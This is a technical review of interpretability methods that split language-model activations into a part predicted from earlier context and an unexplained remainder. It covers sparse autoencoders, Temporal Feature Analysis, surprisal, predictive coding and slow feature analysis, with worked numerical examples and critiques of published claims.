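# Methods for separating predicted from unexplained components in neural network activations

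## What it means to split an activation into a predicted and an unexplained part

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. When the network processes a sequence, such as a text, those numbers depend heavily on what came before. Halfway through a recipe, a language model's internal state reflects that the text is in English and that it is a recipe for soup. Nearly all of this was already reflected in its state one word earlier. The methods described here try to separate what was already there from what the current word adds. Some predict the internal state from earlier context, subtract the prediction from the actual state, and study both the prediction and the remainder. Others look for a signal of surprise that the network itself computes.

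### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is often split into several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. At each position, the model keeps a running sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Information that one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it.

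An activation, written x_t, is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one position t. Often it is the value of the residual stream at that point. Statisticians call the part that a prediction misses a "residual", but the residual stream includes both the predicted and the missed parts, so this report calls the missed part the "remainder" to avoid confusion.

The activation x_t contains the effect of token t, which a predictor restricted to earlier positions does not receive as input. The network also uses x_t to predict token t+1. The remainder can therefore include the identity of token t, its effect on the meaning of the sentence, or information used to predict token t+1, and subtraction alone does not separate these.

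### The split with two numbers

The activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that several of these studies use, have 2,304 numbers each. Two are enough to show the idea. Suppose three successive tokens produce

x₁ = (4, 1), x₂ = (4, 3), x₃ = (5, 0).

Take the average of the first two vectors as the prediction for x₃. That gives (4, 2), and the remainder is what has to be added to reach the actual vector:

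(5, 0) = (4, 2) + (1, −2).

Other predictors give other remainders for the same activation.

| Predictor | Prediction for x₃ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Average of x₁ and x₂ | (4, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Copy of x₂ | (4, 3) | (1, −3) |
| Straight line through x₁ and x₂, continued one step | (4, 5) | (1, −5) |
| Best weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, with weights chosen after seeing x₃ | (5, 0) | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum in the last row is 1.875·x₁ − 0.625·x₂, and choosing those weights requires already knowing x₃. The zero remainder therefore shows only that x₃ is a weighted sum of the earlier vectors, which is weaker than showing that it could have been predicted from them. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) reports that the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of a language model's activation. That figure also comes from projecting the actual activation onto the span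 of its predecessors, so the same caveat applies. A claim about a "predictable part" is incomplete unless it names the predictor and its inputs.

Most forecasting predictors come from linear regression. The simplest prediction is A·x_{t−1} + b, where the matrix A and the vector b minimize the average squared length of the remainder over many examples. For Gemma-2-2B, the matrix has about 5.3 million entries. That is enough to fit chance patterns in the sample, so the predictor should be scored on texts not used for fitting.

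The usual score is variance explained, also written R². *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite for interpretability tools, uses the standard formula, which amounts to

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̂ is the prediction or reconstruction and x̄ is the mean activation over the whole data set. A perfect prediction scores 1. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a predictor that does worse than this scores below 0.

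A prediction can make up most of a vector's squared length and still explain little or none of the variance. In the example, the squared length of x₃ is 25, that of the prediction (4, 2) is 20 and that of the remainder is 5, so the prediction holds 80% of the squared length. Suppose (4, 2) is also the mean over a long text. A predictor that always outputs (4, 2) gets the same 80% on this token, but its variance explained over the text is zero. Lubana and colleagues found a similar gap with Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), their method for splitting activations into a predicted and a novel code. On web text, the predicted code supplied about 80% of the reconstruction by length, but on its own it explained 17% of the variance.

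### Dictionaries and probes

Splitting an activation doesn't show what either part represents. One common tool for interpreting the parts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes a code z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), where σ sets most entries to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec·z + b_dec. Each entry of the code is a feature. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) train dictionaries of 16,384 features with a budget of 20 active features per token in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. Because so few features are active at once, a person can look at the texts that activate a given feature and guess what it represents.

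To build a probe, a researcher picks a quantity and trains a simple model to predict it from frozen activations. For example, *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recover the subject of an exam question, the particular question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form a simple model can extract, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers often test that by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs and checking whether its behaviour changes.

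### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Two more quantities describe the model's output rather than its activations. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that then appeared:

surprisal(w_t) = −log p(w_t | w_1 … w_{t−1}).

Surprisal is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 1/2 has 0.69 nats, and one with probability 1/1,000 has 6.9. Entropy, H = −Σ p_v log p_v, is the expected surprisal of the next token, summed over every token v in the vocabulary. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a median entropy of 1.74 nats for the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on web text, which is about as uncertain as a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies.

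We can now ask three different questions about the same token. How much of the activation can an outside predictor recover from earlier context? Does the network itself contain a signal that tracks the gap between what it predicted and what arrived? How improbable was the token under the model's output?

How much of the activations an outside predictor can recover depends on both the activations and the predictor. Every predictor, good or bad, leaves a remainder, so the existence of a remainder is not evidence that the network computes it.

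Showing that the network itself represents prediction error, which this report calls prediction error encoding, requires different evidence. Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted Llama's activations at one layer by input surprise, meaning how improbable the incoming token had been, and averaged within each group. The averages fell along an ordered curve, as they also did when sorted by the entropy of the upcoming prediction. But steering along the entropy curve for the model's own text barely changed the output entropy, whereas the representation of input surprise did affect it. A probe alone would not have revealed this difference, because both quantities could be read from the activations.

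Surprisal is a single number about the output. Two tokens can have the same surprisal and push the activation in unrelated directions.

An improbable word can still have a largely predictable activation. Suppose a recipe says "Scatter the soup with chopped chervil", where most cooks would write "parsley". If the model gave "chervil" a probability of one in a thousand, its surprisal is high, at 6.9 nats. But the text is still a recipe and the word still names a garnish, so a decent predictor should recover much of the activation and leave a remainder that mainly reflects which herb it was. We can't tell from either the surprisal or the remainder whether some direction inside the network represents the word as unlikely. Conversely, the full stop at the end of the last instruction may be almost certain, with a surprisal near zero, and still have an activation quite unlike that of the noun before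 it.

Psycholinguists have met the same problem in models of human readers. Vigly, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process*, use typing errors as their test case: a misspelled word is a very improbable string, but it hardly alters what a reader takes the sentence to mean. As *Comprehension effort as the cost of inference* explains, the standard argument for treating surprisal as the size of a change in belief assumes that an interpretation fixes the visible text exactly. Typing errors break that assumption. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, write the relation out for beliefs Y about sentence structure:

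surprisal(w) = D_KL( p(Y | context, w) ‖ p(Y | context) ) + expected value of −log p(w | Y, context).

The first term measures how much beliefs about structure change when the word arrives, and the second measures how improbable the word remains after that change. Neither term can be negative, so a small change in beliefs is compatible with arbitrarily large surprisal. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" produce similar structural updates but very different surprisals. The formula applies to probability distributions and does not carry over directly to activation vectors.

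Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, fitted a straight line to GPT-2's activations on three successive words, extended it one step, and measured the distance from the extrapolated point to the actual activation. Over a corpus of about 10,000 words, this distance had a correlation of only .044 with surprisal. Some surprising words had activations close to the extrapolated point, while some unsurprising words had activations far from it. The study tested only one crude predictor and measured the length of the remainder but not its direction. A better predictor might well leave remainders that follow surprisal more closely. Still, the result shows that neither measure should be substituted for the other without checking.

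### Predictive coding

The idea of dividing a signal into prediction and error has a long history in neuroscience. Its best-known form is predictive coding. *Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (Rao and Ballard, 1999) presents it as a model of how the brain processes images through a hierarchy of levels. Each higher level predicts the activity of the level below and sends that prediction down through feedback connections. The lower level returns only the difference between the prediction and its actual activity, which the higher level uses to correct its estimate, and the cycle repeats.

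Rao and Ballard trained such a network on natural images and compared it with endstopping, a known effect in the visual cortex in which some cells respond strongly to a short bar but weakly or not at all when the bar extends beyond the patch of the image they cover. Short isolated bars are rare in natural images, so the model predicts the middle of a long bar well from its surroundings but predicts a short bar poorly, which produces a larger error. With feedback in place, 28 of the 32 error units showed endstopping, and only 5 did after the feedback was removed.

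*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2024) describes predictive coding as a general theory of cortical function in which prediction errors also drive learning. If a system transmits only what it failed to predict, its errors are the natural thing to study when interpreting it. Lubana and colleagues cite computational neuroscience as the inspiration for TFA.

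That is a reason to try the split on language models, but it isn't evidence that they work this way. Standard transformers aren't built with separate prediction and error units. When a transformer runs, activity passes from lower layers to higher ones, with no feedback to correct a lower layer's estimate. Training does use errors, but backpropagation computes them from the final output and sends them backward to adjust the weights, and it isn't used when the finished model processes a text. A transformer could still learn to compute something like an error signal. Even in networks with purpose-built error units, the errors need careful interpretation, because Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, found that large errors need not coincide with surprising features of the input.

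The direction of prediction also differs. In Rao and Ballard's simulations, which used still images, one level predicted another, whereas most of the methods here predict a later position in a sequence from earlier ones. *ReSAE* (2026) applies prediction across levels to interpretability. It trains each SAE on the part of a layer's activation that a linear regression from an earlier layer does not predict. This remainder is what the intervening layers added beyond that regression, not what the current word added.

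### What each part can hide

Splitting activations is useful in practice because one part tends to obscure the other, and which part is obscured depends on the tool. In the two-number example, x₂ = (4, 3) and x₃ = (5, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. By that measure the two steps are much alike, although the second number has dropped from 3 to 0. With real activations, comparing whole vectors may reveal little more than that two tokens come from the same document.

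Standard SAEs tend to err the other way. They encode each token separately, which Luo and colleagues argue favours features tied to particular tokens and obscures the topic, style or task that the model represents across tokens. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of an SAE feature for the word "The" at the start of sentences. In "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", they would expect a feature for plant biology to stay active throughout and one for plural nouns to appear at "plants". If an SAE returns only the second sort, the model may have no lasting representation of the topic, or the SAE may have missed it. Bhalla and colleagues think the second explanation is more plausible. Consistent with this, when Lubana and colleagues divided activations into a slowly and a quickly changing part of equal energy, standard SAE codes were more similar to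 the quick part (0.54) than to the slow part (0.35 to 0.37).

The split depends on what can be predicted from earlier text, not on meaning, so the same topic can fall in either part. When the word "Photosynthesis" introduces the topic of plant biology, a predictor working from earlier text would leave that topic in the unexplained part. At the next word, the topic is already in the context, so it belongs to the predicted part.

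## Theory: what is assumed when a signal is divided into prediction and remainder

How much of the word "Photosynthesis" ends up in the remainder depends on how good the prediction was. The natural benchmark is the best possible prediction from the past. Engineers call the remainder from that prediction the "innovation". Nobody can compute the innovation of a language model's activations exactly, but for simple signals it takes a few lines of algebra, and those examples show several ways in which dividing a signal into prediction and remainder can mislead.

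### The innovation

The innovation at step t is

e_t = x_t − E[x_t | past],

where E[x_t | past] is the expected value of x_t given everything up to step t−1. No other predictor that uses the same past has a smaller average squared error.

A signal might record the topic of a text as +1 for cooking and −1 for botany, with a probability of 0.02 that the topic switches at each token. After a cooking token, the expected next value is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The innovation, which is the actual value minus the expected value, is 0.04 if the text stays with cooking and −1.96 if it switches to botany. The average squared innovation is 0.0784, and the 2% of tokens at which the topic switches contribute 98% of it.

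The innovation is uncorrelated with the past. Given a particular past, the prediction is a fixed number, so the expected value of e_t is E[x_t | past] − E[x_t | past] = 0. Now let f be any quantity that depends only on the past, such as an earlier activation or its square. Averaging first over what can still happen at step t, and then over all pasts, gives

E[e_t · f] = E[ f · E[e_t | past] ] = 0.

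Earlier innovations depend only on the past too, so successive innovations are uncorrelated. The innovation is also uncorrelated with the prediction, so their variances add up to the variance of x_t. In the topic example, 0.9216 + 0.0784 = 1. Because the variances add up, we can speak of the "share" of variance that a prediction explains.

The innovation is uncorrelated with the previous topic but not independent of it. After a cooking token the innovation is 0.04 or −1.96, and after a botany token it is −0.04 or 1.96. A nonlinear probe could therefore recover the previous topic from the innovation every time, even though a linear regression would find no relationship. Finding information about the past in a remainder therefore does not by itself prove that the predictor was bad.

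The argument also holds only for the optimal predictor, and most predictors used in practice are linear. The remainder from the best linear predictor is guaranteed only to be uncorrelated with the inputs and with weighted sums of them, so a nonlinear function of the inputs can still predict it completely. For example, the series y_t = 1 − 2·y_{t−1}², started at 0.3, runs 0.82, −0.34, 0.76 and continues to vary between −1 and 1. Over the long run its successive values have zero correlation, so a linear predictor explains none of the variance, while a predictor that squares its input explains all of it. The linear remainder would look like white noise even though the first value determines all the later ones.

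The prediction and remainder can also be orthogonal for a single token, which is easy to confuse with the result above. In the earlier two-number example, the prediction (4, 2) and the remainder (1, −2) happen to be perpendicular, because 4·1 + 2·(−2) = 0. The result above is about averages over many tokens, and neither kind of orthogonality implies the other. Lubana and colleagues describe the two parts in TFA as orthogonal in the single-token sense.

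### One series, several predictors

Consider the series

x_t = 0.9·x_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is fresh noise at each step. If x has variance 1, the noise must have variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The best prediction from the whole past is 0.9·x_{t−1}. It explains 81% of the variance, and the innovation is ε_t.

Now withhold the last value, so that the predictor has only x_{t−2}. Substituting the equation into itself gives

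x_t = 0.81·x_{t−2} + 0.9·ε_{t−1} + ε_t.

The prediction is 0.81·x_{t−2}, which explains 0.81² or about 66% of the variance. The signal is exactly the same as before.

| Prediction for x_t | Variance explained | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9·x_{t−1} | 81% | ε_t |
| x_{t−1}, copied | 80% | ε_t − 0.1·x_{t−1} |
| 0.81·x_{t−2} | 66% | ε_t + 0.9·ε_{t−1} |
| 0.35·x_{t−10} | 12% | a weighted sum of the last ten noise terms |

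The copying predictor scores only one point below the optimum, but its remainder has a correlation of −0.22 with the previous value. The remainder tends to be low after a high value because the series drifts back towards its mean and copying does not account for this.

With x_{t−2} as the only input, the remainder at step t includes ε_{t−1}, which was new only at the previous step. Neighbouring remainders therefore share a noise term and have a correlation of about 0.5. Someone who trained a dictionary on these remainders might report a feature that lasts for two steps. The noise terms are independent, so that duration would come entirely from the choice of predictor.

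The split therefore depends on both the signal and the predictor. To check the predictor, one can fit a second one that predicts the remainder from the past. If it succeeds on new data, the first predictor missed something, but if it fails, there may still be a pattern that neither could express, as with the squared series. For vectors, subtracting a prediction also changes the metric, because directions that were easy to predict shrink relative to the rest.

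### A change of state is not a prediction error

A network's activation is closer to a running estimate, which the network revises as tokens come in, than to the incoming observation that x_t has represented so far. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, maintains such an estimate and gives an explicit formula for revising it.

Suppose the filter expects the hidden quantity to be 10, with a variance of 4. A measurement of 13 comes in, and the measuring device has a noise variance of 4. The prediction error is 13 − 10 = 3. The filter multiplies it by the gain, which compares its own uncertainty with the total:

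gain = 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5,
new estimate = 10 + 0.5·3 = 11.5.

The error was 3 and the estimate moved by 1.5. The variance drops from 4 to 2.

With a noisier device, of variance 12, the gain would be 0.25 and the same error of 3 would move the estimate by only 0.75. With a perfect device, the estimate would move by the full 3. The gain also falls with repeated measurements. If the hidden quantity stays constant and the original device keeps measuring it, the gain falls to 1/3 at the second measurement and 1/4 at the third, so an error of 3 would move the estimate by 1 and 0.75 respectively.

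The state can also change without any error. Suppose the quantity normally rises by 2 per step and the last estimate was 8. The filter forecasts 10. If the measurement is also 10, the estimate has moved by 2 and the error is zero. If the measurement is 13, the estimate goes from 8 to 11.5, and 2 of those 3.5 units were already in the forecast.

An outside predictor fitted to activations and given the filter's earlier state can forecast an estimate of 10. Its remainder is then 1.5, which is the gain times the error rather than the error itself. If the gain never changes, the remainder and the error are proportional, and no probe could tell them apart. Separating them experimentally requires varying the reliability of the input or the network's prior uncertainty.

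The new estimate can also be computed as 0.5·10 + 0.5·13, a weighted average of forecast and measurement. A network could therefore update its estimate correctly without ever computing or encoding the prediction error. The filter does have to carry forward its estimate and the variance of that estimate. Together these are a simple case of a belief state, a summary of what past observations imply about something hidden.

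### Reading a sparse autoencoder as a probability model

Standard SAEs contain no predictor. Lubana and colleagues argue that they make an assumption about time anyway, and that one can read it off the training loss. For a text of T tokens, with codes z_t and a dictionary D, a typical loss is

L = Σ_t ‖x_t − D·z_t‖² + λ·Σ_t R(z_t).

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second charges for codes that are not sparse, for example by adding up the absolute values of their entries. Taking the exponential of −L turns both sums into products:

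exp(−L) = Π_t exp(−‖x_t − D·z_t‖²) × Π_t exp(−λ·R(z_t)).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the codes given the activations is proportional to a likelihood times a prior. The first product has the form of a likelihood in which each activation is D·z_t plus Gaussian noise. The second has the form of a prior, which specifies how plausible each code is before the activation is observed. Minimizing L therefore means finding the most probable codes given the activations, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. The prior is a product of one factor per token, and the factor is the same for every token, so under this prior the codes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) over time. This is Proposition 4.1 of the paper.

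*Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) had already given a maximum-likelihood interpretation of sparse coding for images, which made its connection with statistically independent codes explicit. Lubana and colleagues apply this interpretation to time. Shuffling a document's activations illustrates their point. The loss does not change, so training on it does not favor codes that make sense in sequence.

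Their appendix goes through four common designs:

| SAE | What the loss or the encoder imposes |
|---|---|
| ReLU | a charge on the sum of absolute values |
| JumpReLU | a charge on the number of active features |
| TopK | exactly K active features at every token |
| BatchTopK | K active features per token on average over a batch |

A penalty on the number of active features doesn't define a proper probability distribution, as Garrigues and Olshausen (2007) note in *Learning Horizontal Connections in a Sparse Coding Model of Natural Images*. Lubana and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that active values are uniformly distributed over a bounded range. For BatchTopK, tokens are only approximately independent, because when one token uses more features, fewer are left for the others. If the prior treats all N tokens in a batch alike, the feature counts of any two tokens have a correlation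 of −1/(N−1), which is negligible in a batch of thousands. The derivation removes this correlation by converting the batch total into a penalty on each token.

The corollary concerns sparsity. The number of active features, n_t, depends only on the code z_t, so if the codes are i.i.d., the counts are too:

P(n_1, …, n_T) = Π_t P(n_t),

with the same distribution at token 5 as at token 500. Against this, Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position, roughly the number of ways in which they vary from text to text. It rose steadily with position in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, whereas in an artificial stationary signal it stayed nearly constant. In the abstract of an earlier version, Lubana and colleagues also report that the reconstruction quality of SAEs gets worse over the course of a sequence.

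### What the data can override

An SAE's prior doesn't guarantee that its fitted codes will be uncorrelated over time. The prior describes the codes before the data come in, while the fitted codes depend on both the prior and the data. Lubana and colleagues write that SAEs fail to capture local correlations as a consequence of the prior, but this doesn't follow from the prior alone.

A one-number "SAE" is enough to show it. Let the activation be a single number x, let the code be a single number z, and let the penalty be λz², which corresponds to an independent Gaussian prior at each step. Minimizing (x − z)² + λz² gives

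z = x / (1 + λ).

The codes are the activations multiplied by a constant. For the series with coefficient 0.9, successive codes have a correlation of exactly 0.9, however large λ is. The absolute-value penalty behaves similarly for a feature that is clearly active. It subtracts λ/2 and sets any negative result to zero, so the feature stays on because its activation stays high. With λ = 1, activations of 3.0, 2.9 and 3.1 become codes of 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6.

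The codes that trained models produce can contain dependencies that the assumed prior leaves out. Luo and colleagues found that ordinary SAE features persist over time, even when trained without any temporal term. Garrigues and Olshausen had earlier found dependencies between features in sparse codes for images. They inferred codes for image patches under an independent prior, picked ten strongly linked features, and compared two models of which ones were active together. The model that treated the features as independent had a divergence of 0.1 from the observed frequencies, while a model with a coupling for each pair of features had a divergence of 0.02.

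Another objection is to the Bayesian reading itself. *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* (Gribonval, 2011) shows that a penalty need not be the negative logarithm of a prior. A statistician may want the average of all possible values, weighted by their probability, rather than the most probable value. With Gaussian noise, this average also solves a penalized least-squares problem, but the penalty generally corresponds to a different prior from the one the MAP reading suggests. *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?* (Gribonval and Machart, 2013) extends the result from plain denoising to general linear problems, which are closer to the case of an SAE with its dictionary.

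This undermines claims about the shape of the prior, such as that it is a Laplace distribution. It does less to undermine the claim of independence over time. In the plain denoising case, an estimate for token t that uses only x_t can be the correct average given the whole text only if the tokens are independent. But nobody has to claim that an SAE makes the best use of the whole text, so the encoder's use of x_t alone might not imply that the tokens are independent. The encoder also needs the neighbouring tokens less than it seems, since the transformer has already copied much of the context into x_t.

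### Where the prior still matters

SAE dictionaries are overcomplete, meaning they have more directions than the activation has dimensions, often several times more. Many different codes can therefore reconstruct the same activation about equally well, so choosing between them requires an assumption beyond the data. *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 1997) uses a prior to make this choice, which removes the redundancy and makes the codes sparse.

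Suppose a dictionary has the directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.71, 0.71),

where d₁ stands for "recipe". The activations at two successive tokens are (1, 0) and (1, 1). One code uses d₁ for the first token and 1.41·d₃ for the second. Another uses d₁ for the first and d₁ + d₂ for the second. Both rebuild the activations exactly, apart from rounding. The absolute values add up to 2.41 for the first code and to 3 for the second, so the standard penalty favours the first. The "recipe" feature then goes off at the second token, although the activation is as consistent with "recipe" as it was before.

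Adding a temporal penalty could change which code is preferred. If the penalty is μ for every unit by which a feature changes between the two tokens, the first code's total becomes 2.41 + 2.41μ, because d₁ drops by 1 and d₃ rises by 1.41. The second code's total becomes 3 + μ, because only d₂ changes, by 1. The second code, which keeps "recipe" on, has the lower total once μ exceeds 0.41. Both codes fit the data equally well at every value of μ, so whether a topic looks continuous here depends on the choice of prior.

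A sparsity penalty allows more active features when the data require them, and ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK encoders can all use more features on later tokens. A TopK encoder uses K features at token 500 whatever the activation contains. If late activations need more than K features, a TopK encoder must either reconstruct them with a larger error or learn single features that stand in for several. The corollary about fixed sparsity is therefore much more serious for TopK than for the other encoders.

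The same reasoning applies to the proposed remedy, TFA, in which Lubana and colleagues move the i.i.d. prior from the whole code to the novel code. This fits the theory better, since true innovations are at least uncorrelated over time. But the prior can't make the novel codes uncorrelated, just as it couldn't make ordinary SAE codes uncorrelated. The predictor given only x_{t−2} left remainders with a correlation of 0.5. Finding out whether TFA leaves similar correlations requires measuring them.

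### When a budget forces features to switch

The arXiv version of the paper adds Proposition 4.2, which covers the case where the budget is too small. It assumes that the activations lie on a smooth surface (a C¹ manifold) with dimension m(x) at the point x, and that the SAE reconstructs them with low error using K features at each point. If K < m(x), then some neighbourhood of x contains two points at which different sets of features are active. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching.

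The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the same K features were active throughout. The decoder is linear, so its outputs would fill at most a flat K-dimensional region. The activations fill m(x) dimensions, and the dimensions missing from the outputs would cause a large error. For example, if activations fill a disc and the SAE can use only one feature at a time, each feature covers one line across the disc, and covering the rest requires other features. Lubana and colleagues infer that nearby activations can get unrelated codes, so that the features don't preserve the shape of the data.

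The main text states the condition as K ≤ m(x), but the appendix proves the result only for K < m(x), and the result can fail when K = m(x). For example, let K = m = 1. If the activations lie on a straight segment along one dictionary direction, a single feature can represent them all without switching. If they lie on a circle, which also has dimension 1, a single feature can't represent them all, so switching is unavoidable. The two cases differ in curvature, which m(x) doesn't measure.

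"Some neighbourhood" also promises less than it seems to, because the neighbourhood may be large. Any fixed set of features does well enough on a sufficiently small patch. For points spread evenly over an m-dimensional ball of radius r, the best flat K-dimensional fit leaves an average squared error of

(m − K)·r² / (m + 2).

For the disc and one feature, this is r²/4. A disc of radius 2 leaves an error of 1, while a disc of radius 0.2 leaves 0.01, an error that an imperfect SAE could easily have. The SAEs that Lubana and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B left between 21% and 31% of the variance on web text unexplained. With errors that large, the proposition does not guarantee that features switch between activations that are close together.

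The statement also does not involve time, so it would hold equally for photographs in random order. The connection with language comes from the separate finding that intrinsic dimension grows along a text, which makes K < m(x) more likely at later tokens. The main text of the ICLR 2026 version keeps Proposition 4.1 and its corollary but drops Proposition 4.2.

### Slow signals and predictable signals

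When predictability is hard to define, one alternative is to look for features that change slowly. *Slow Feature Analysis* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) introduced a method that computes many nonlinear functions of the input and then finds the combinations that vary least over time. In a hierarchical model of the visual system, the method learned features that stayed stable when an object moved or changed size.

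*Predictive Coding and the Slowness Principle* (Creutzig and Sprekeler, 2008) gives the linear form of the slowness objective, which is to find the output y with mean 0, variance 1 and the smallest average squared rate of change. Without the variance condition, a constant output would be optimal. Each further output must be uncorrelated with those already found. All outputs must depend only on the current input, so the method cannot produce slow outputs by averaging over time.

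For a signal measured in steps, with correlation ρ between successive values, the quantity to minimize is

Δ = average of (y_{t+1} − y_t)² = 2 − 2ρ.

The best linear prediction from the last value explains ρ² of the variance. Slowness depends on the sign of the correlation, and predictability doesn't.

| Signal | ρ | Δ | Variance explained by the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic with occasional switches | 0.96 | 0.08 | 92% |
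| x_t = 0.9·x_{t−1} + noise | 0.9 | 0.2 | 81% |
| Pure noise | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| x_t = −0.9·x_{t−1} + noise | −0.9 | 3.8 | 81% |
| +1, −1, +1, −1, … | −1 | 4 | 100% |

The alternating signal in the last row changes as fast as these rules allow, but it is perfectly predictable. Similarly, in a list of one-token words separated by commas, a feature for "this token is a comma" flips at every step, and the next flip is easy to predict.

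Creutzig and Sprekeler derived the relation between the two measures for Gaussian signals, linear functions and predictions one step ahead. In the notation used here, the unexplained share of the variance is Δ − Δ²/4, so Δ = 0.2 and Δ = 3.8 both give 0.19. Their predictive method compresses the current input into a summary that retains information about the next one, and a parameter β sets the weight of predictive information relative to compression. A component enters the summary once β exceeds 1/ρ², which is about 1.23 for both the series with coefficient 0.9 and the one with −0.9, while pure noise never enters. Slow feature analysis would rank the 0.9 series ahead of noise and the −0.9 series behind it. This discrepancy arises in discrete time, which includes token sequences, and Creutzig and Sprekeler expect it to vanish in continuous time.

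Their derivation also assumes that the series has the same statistics forwards and backwards. A vector that makes a quarter turn at each step breaks that assumption:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), …

The rule that rotates (a, b) to (−b, a) predicts every step exactly. Yet each coordinate has zero correlation with its own previous value, and after scaling to variance 1, the slowness measure Δ is 2 in every direction, the same as for uncorrelated noise.

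Slow features are a special case of predictable ones, as *Graph-based Predictable Feature Analysis* (2016) observes. *Learning predictable factors from sequences* (Gorgan Mohammadi, Halvagal and Zenke, 2024), a poster on how animals might learn from a stream of sensations, makes the same point in its subtitle, "it's not only about slow features".

In motivating TFA, Lubana and colleagues group the predictable part of a signal with what changes slowly, and the novel part with what changes quickly. This is a reasonable shorthand for topics that last for hundreds of tokens, but it fails for list punctuation and other regular alternations, which change quickly and are still predictable. They also find that ordinary SAE codes resemble the fast-changing part of the activations more than the slow part. This is evidence about speed, but some of the fast-changing part may have been entirely predictable.

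## Regression measurements: how much of a language model's activations can be predicted

Researchers can use algebra to calculate the predictable share of an artificial series exactly, but for a language model they have to estimate it from activations. Their regressions use different inputs to make the prediction, so "unexplained" means something different in each.

| Input to the prediction of x_t | What the remainder contains |
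|---|---|
| Earlier activations, with weights chosen after seeing x_t | Whatever lies outside the span of the earlier activations |
| Earlier activations, with one rule for all texts | Whatever that rule could not forecast |
| x_t itself, passed through a sparse dictionary | What the dictionary failed to rebuild |
| The current token without its context | Mostly what the context contributed |

### Projecting an activation onto its past

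To obtain their figure of up to 80% for 500 tokens of context, Lubana and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For a token at position t, they computed the weighted sum of the previous w activations that comes closest to x_t:

c_t = a₁·x_{t−1} + … + a_w·x_{t−w}.

This is the projection of x_t onto the span of the earlier activations. They did the same at position t in many texts and compared variances across texts, summed over the dimensions d of the activation:

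share explained = Σ_d var(c_{t,d}) / Σ_d var(x_{t,d}).

The predictable share of the activations rises with position t, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the ICLR version, Lubana and colleagues fit the curve 1.31 − 1.58·t^(−0.17) to one model and 1.35 − 1.52·t^(−0.14) to the other. The fitted shares are 59% and 55% at position 100, and 76% and 71% at position 500.

Before projecting, they subtracted the mean activation over all texts at that position, so a component shared by every text can't account for the 80%. Anything that distinguishes one text from another, such as its language, topic or vocabulary, still counts toward it.

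### Why the 80% is not a forecast

As in the two-number example, the weights are fitted to x_t itself, so with enough of them the projection can match any activation. If activations were pure noise, spread evenly over all dimensions and unrelated from one token to the next, no forecast could explain any of their variance. A projection onto w earlier activations would still explain, on average, w/2,304 of it in Gemma-2-2B and w/4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers.

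| Earlier tokens | Gemma-2-2B, pure noise | Llama-3.1-8B, pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 161 | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| 500 | 21.7% | 12.2% |
| 2,304 | 100% | 56% |

Gemma's score would be 100% at 2,304 tokens for any text whose earlier activations are linearly independent. The fitted curves give less than 90% at that length, so they can't hold for long contexts.

Chance accounts for only part of the 80%. If a share s of the variance lay in the span of the context and the rest were noise of this kind, the projection would explain s + (1 − s)·0.217 of the variance. This equals 0.80 when s is about 0.74.

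Lubana and colleagues plot two baselines, "random directions" and "first token". The random-directions baseline rules out the possibility that any 500 directions would do as well, but not the possibility that activations from another text would. If the activations of all texts lay in the same 400 dimensions, 500 random directions would capture only about 22% of an activation, while 500 activations from an unrelated text would normally capture all of it. Real activations are less concentrated than that, but they vary much more in some directions than in others. A stricter control would project onto the same number of activations from other texts. The first-token baseline, judging by its name, uses only the activation at the start of the text. Models often produce an unusually large activation there, and the baseline tests whether that one direction is enough.

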